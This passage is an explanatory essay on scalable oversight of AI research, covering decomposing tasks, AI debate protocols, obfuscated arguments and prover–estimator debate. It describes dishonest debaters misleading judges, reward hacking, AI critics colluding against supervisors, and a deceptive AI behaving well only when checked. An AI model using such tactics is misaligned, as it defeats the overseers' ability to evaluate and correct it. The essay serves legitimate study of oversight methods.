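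They could, however, build the machine and feel the air. Paul Christiano, who helped develop several methods of scalable oversight, responds in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. He presents this as practical experience and gives little argument for it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, makes the same claim about alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

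The two sides are partly talking about different outputs. Yudkowsky has in mind an action large enough to end the danger from AI, which people may be able to try only once. Christiano agrees that there will be a first critical attempt, but expects people to learn a lot from experiments beforehand.

How easily people can evaluate research also depends on its subject. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, distinguishes three kinds of work:

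| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They measure a number. | Reducing a language model's prediction errors |
| Normal science | They run experiments, test predictions and sometimes check the mathematics. | Biology, physics and much of alignment research |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it. | Philosophy, predictions about the distant future, overall strategies for AI safety |

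Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a fairly weak one with conceptual research, where experts keep disagreeing for a long time. Splitting conceptual research into parts helps less because the parts are also hard to evaluate. A judge can divide a strategy for AI safety into 50 assumptions, but can still only think and argue about the ones that no experiment can test. Christiano concedes that some of the highest-level questions about alignment will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning, because AI companies can build valuable products without answering them.

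Expertise is also hard to divide. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, however many small tasks they divided it into. Human string theorists might be in the same position when judging a far more capable AI's work. But Carlsmith is mainly interested in AI research at the level of the best human experts, which should be considerably easier to evaluate.

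Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, suggest why splitting an argument into steps may not make expert knowledge accessible. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument whose every step a layperson can check. The expert may rely on concepts that took years to learn, or on a sense of what usually works. An AI's reasons could have the same problem on a larger scale. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be short in a form an AI can judge, but far too long for the AI to write out in a form people can judge.

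Some alignment researchers also object that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work, a problem familiar from large companies. Suppose a business owner who knows no law hires a lawyer who knows nothing about the business. An owner who was also an expert in contracts would probably write a better contract than the two of them together. Checking has the same problem. The lawyer can confirm that a clause is valid and the owner can say what the business needs, but deciding whether the clause meets that need takes both kinds of knowledge.

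Defenders of splitting reply that large organizations achieve things no individual could, and that AI systems have advantages over office workers. Copies of one model could share the same goal, and developers would not have to teach each new copy how to work with the others. These are good reasons to expect AI teams to split work better than people do. But if the method has to work for every part of a hard problem, it fails when even one important part can't be split.

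### When sound parts make a bad whole

In a formal proof, sound parts make a sound whole because the kernel also checks how they fit together. For most other work, this is an assumption. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) calls it "part-to-complete generalization" and says it still needs to be tested. The paper proposes training a highly capable AI to split hard tasks into subtasks that a human-level AI can carry out and judge. The capable AI would then put the results together.

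Their example is an AI agent that has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group. It has three subtasks:

- ask one person which restaurants they like;
- find a restaurant that everyone likes;
- book a table at a given restaurant.

A judge could approve all three. If the agent asks everybody, finds a restaurant they all like and then books it, it makes one reservation. But the agent could book a table at every restaurant anyone names, and only then look for one that suits everybody. If five people each name three different restaurants, the agent makes 15 reservations for one dinner. Each booking is acceptable on its own, but together they leave restaurants holding tables that nobody will use.

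The formal tests for plans might not catch this either, because the group ends up with a table and every step is possible. Someone would have to include "no unnecessary reservations" in the goal. That is easy for a dinner, but harder when the judge doesn't understand what the combined steps might do.

One of the three remedies Mai and colleagues suggest is for developers to restrict how the AI may combine subtasks. A ban on loops within loops would have prevented the bad version, in which the agent loops over all the people and, for each person, loops over their list of restaurants. But many harmless programs also need such loops, and an agent could make too many bookings without nesting loops.

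They also suggest making the subtasks about as difficult as a human-level judge can handle. With simpler subtasks, more of the difficulty lies in how the AI combines them. This makes the first two premises hard to satisfy together, since smaller parts are easier to judge but have more connections to check.

Finally, the judge could read a summary of the complete solution. A summary such as "book every restaurant, then choose one" would make the problem obvious. But the judge might not understand every detail and would have to trust that the summary left out nothing important.

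Barnes and Christiano encountered a similar fault in their experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater could make only true claims that together gave a misleading impression, leaving the opponent no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer was better in light of everything said in it, so that the opponent could challenge the overall impression directly. This lets the judge check the link between the parts separately, but the judge still has to recognize a bad link, which Ought's judges often failed to do.

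### Finding the faulty part

A judge who can't check everything can check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the parts is faulty and the judge recognizes every fault, the chance of finding at least one in *k* checks is about

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose a work has 1,000 parts and the judge checks 30 at random. If 100 parts are faulty, the judge will find at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only one part is faulty, the chance of finding it is 3%. Sampling therefore works well when the conclusion would survive a few errors, but badly when a single error could invalidate it.

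A judge that recognizes only half of the faults, at random, still has about a 79% chance of finding one of the 100. A judge that always misses the same kind of fault is a much bigger problem, because more checks won't find those faults. Yudkowsky argues that human mistakes are often regular and predictable in this way, so an AI that learns to win people's approval will also learn to exploit them.

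Researchers hoped to avoid relying on luck by having a second AI look for the fault. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides which one wins. One system splits its argument into subclaims, the other picks a subclaim to attack, and they repeat this until they reach a question simple enough for the person to judge. Even if an argument had a million steps, the person would need to check only the one the opponent disputed.

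*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. The critic says one function gives the wrong result. The author traces the function step by step, and the critic challenges a step that uses an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses a different version. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program, but this works only if the critic can find the fault.

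### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the faulty step. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A small number shows how it can arise. Suppose someone says that 8,051 is prime and offers two subclaims:

- No prime number below 50 divides 8,051.
- No prime number from 50 to 89 divides 8,051.

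If both were true, 8,051 would be prime, because every number above 1 that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root (here about 89.7). An opponent can show that the conclusion is false without finding a factor. If an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,051 the remainder is different, so at least one of the subclaims is false, but the test does not show which.

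With a number this small, the opponent can try the 24 primes up to 89 and find that 8,051 is 83 × 97, so the second subclaim is false. For a number with hundreds of digits, a computer can still run a test like this quickly, but nobody may be able to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime although nobody has published its factors. In such a case, the honest debater can say only that one of the two subclaims must be wrong.

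The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's argument, which consists of a test and a proof that the test works. The judge therefore sees two arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error but cannot point to one. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that factoring is very hard, so nobody should expect to find the error in the dishonest argument, whereas any error in the proof would be easier to find. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about physics questions, such as one about an iceberg and another about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could make an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and it would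 look just like an honest one.

The debater chooses a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the debater eventually collects enough false subclaims to support it, without needing to know which ones are false.

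Honest arguments can be long too, so a judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument. Two honest arguments about the physics questions had each reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. At the most detailed level, the two sides disagreed most over whether a subclaim was almost certain or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, and most people can't reasonably be that sure about a physics question.

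Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be trustworthy only when a random search would also find the fault. This requires an argument that is small enough to search or that fails only if it contains many errors. They believe that many important decisions don't have arguments of either kind.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the fault. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until the judge can settle the question directly.

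Suppose Alice uses the two-part argument to claim that a huge number is prime. She has chosen the dividing point so that neither she nor Bob knows which half contains a factor. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 50%. Alice then has to say which estimate is wrong and in which direction, but she can only guess. Bob wins if neither of them can find a mistake in his estimates, so Alice gains nothing by making an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

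Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- Completeness: if Alice is honest and can split a true claim into subclaims that she can answer, she can win against any Bob, provided the split is stable.
- Soundness: if Alice is dishonest, an honest Bob can win on average, even when her split is unstable or obfuscated, with computing effort comparable to hers.

A split is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. A split into 20 subclaims that must all be true is unstable because, as with the earlier plan of 20 steps, the chance that all of them hold could be zero even if Bob gives each a probability of 95%. An honest Alice would have to show that his estimates should be closer to 100%, and the judges of the physics debates had trouble with such small differences.

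The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to be safe. Many plans and chains of reasoning are unstable in this way. An author can sometimes fix this by adding independent support. For example, a programmer can supply many tests, so that a judge who has doubts about each one can still be confident in the program as a whole. But there may be true claims for which nobody can find a stable argument.

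The proof also assumes that the problem can be split repeatedly into questions that people can answer, and it treats their answers as the standard of truth. It doesn't show that real work can be split this way or that people answer the final questions correctly. Of the four premises, it helps with the two about finding faults and about authors who hide them, but largely assumes the other two, that suitable parts exist and that they add up to the whole. The paper's first version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability wrongly, which three of the authors later found and fixed.

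*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to debate further.

Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of catching an error. If Alice had said 50, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and Bob's chance could be as low as 1 in 50.

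If the debate goes through several levels of subclaims, these chances multiply:

chance of catching a false claim in one debate ≥ (1 ÷ *ρ*)<sup>*d*</sup>

where *d* is the number of levels and *ρ* measures how sensitive each conclusion is to errors. In the example with 66 papers, *ρ* is about 4. With three levels like this, Bob catches a false claim at least once in 64 debates on average, so about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance. Each debate needs one human judgement at the end. Checking every subclaim at the lowest level would need 99<sup>3</sup>, or about 970,000.

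The savings disappear when a plan needs every step. With 20 steps at each of three levels, *ρ* is 20 and the chance is 1 in 8,000, which is no better than picking one of the 8,000 lowest-level steps at random.

This protocol gives stronger guarantees than the earlier one. It works for each individual claim instead of on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In the earlier proof, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way, which could make it harder to find in training.

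Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better for these problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Doing better would require knowing something about how people reach those answers. They defend the restriction on sensitive arguments as reasonable, since people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right. That is sensible advice for a judge, but the best available plan may need every step to work.

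### Whether an AI critic would be honest

These proofs show that honest strategies can win, but developers still have to train AI systems to use them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training models by debate, with a weaker AI as judge. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, and RLAIF is training in which an AI provides the scores. Debate reduced reward hacking, but the researchers expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. The researchers measured success by whether the final answer was correct, and warn that outside mathematics a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

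Yudkowsky also raises the possibility that sufficiently capable AI systems would cooperate against their human supervisors. An AI checking another's design could let a dangerous flaw through in return for a share of whatever the designer gained. Christiano answers that developers don't have to rely on what the systems want, because they can keep training until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. He also thinks AI may become better than people at research before it becomes better at manipulating them, partly because developers will train it mainly for research.

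Selecting critics in this way could discourage cooperation, but it rewards objections the judge finds compelling. If the judge can't tell a good objection from a bad one, training will favour persuasive critics, whether or not they are right. An honest critic may also be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, so the method can fail even if the two systems never cooperate.

When a judge can't evaluate the work well enough, Carlsmith suggests also examining the system that produced it. Developers could study how an AI behaves on tasks where people can check the results, look inside the model for signs of deception, and then estimate whether it will behave the same way on tasks people can't check. However, a deceptive AI could behave well whenever it predicted that someone would check its work. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating empirical alignment research first, because experiments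 can test whether the research is good, and using it to develop better ways to evaluate conceptual research and detect deception.
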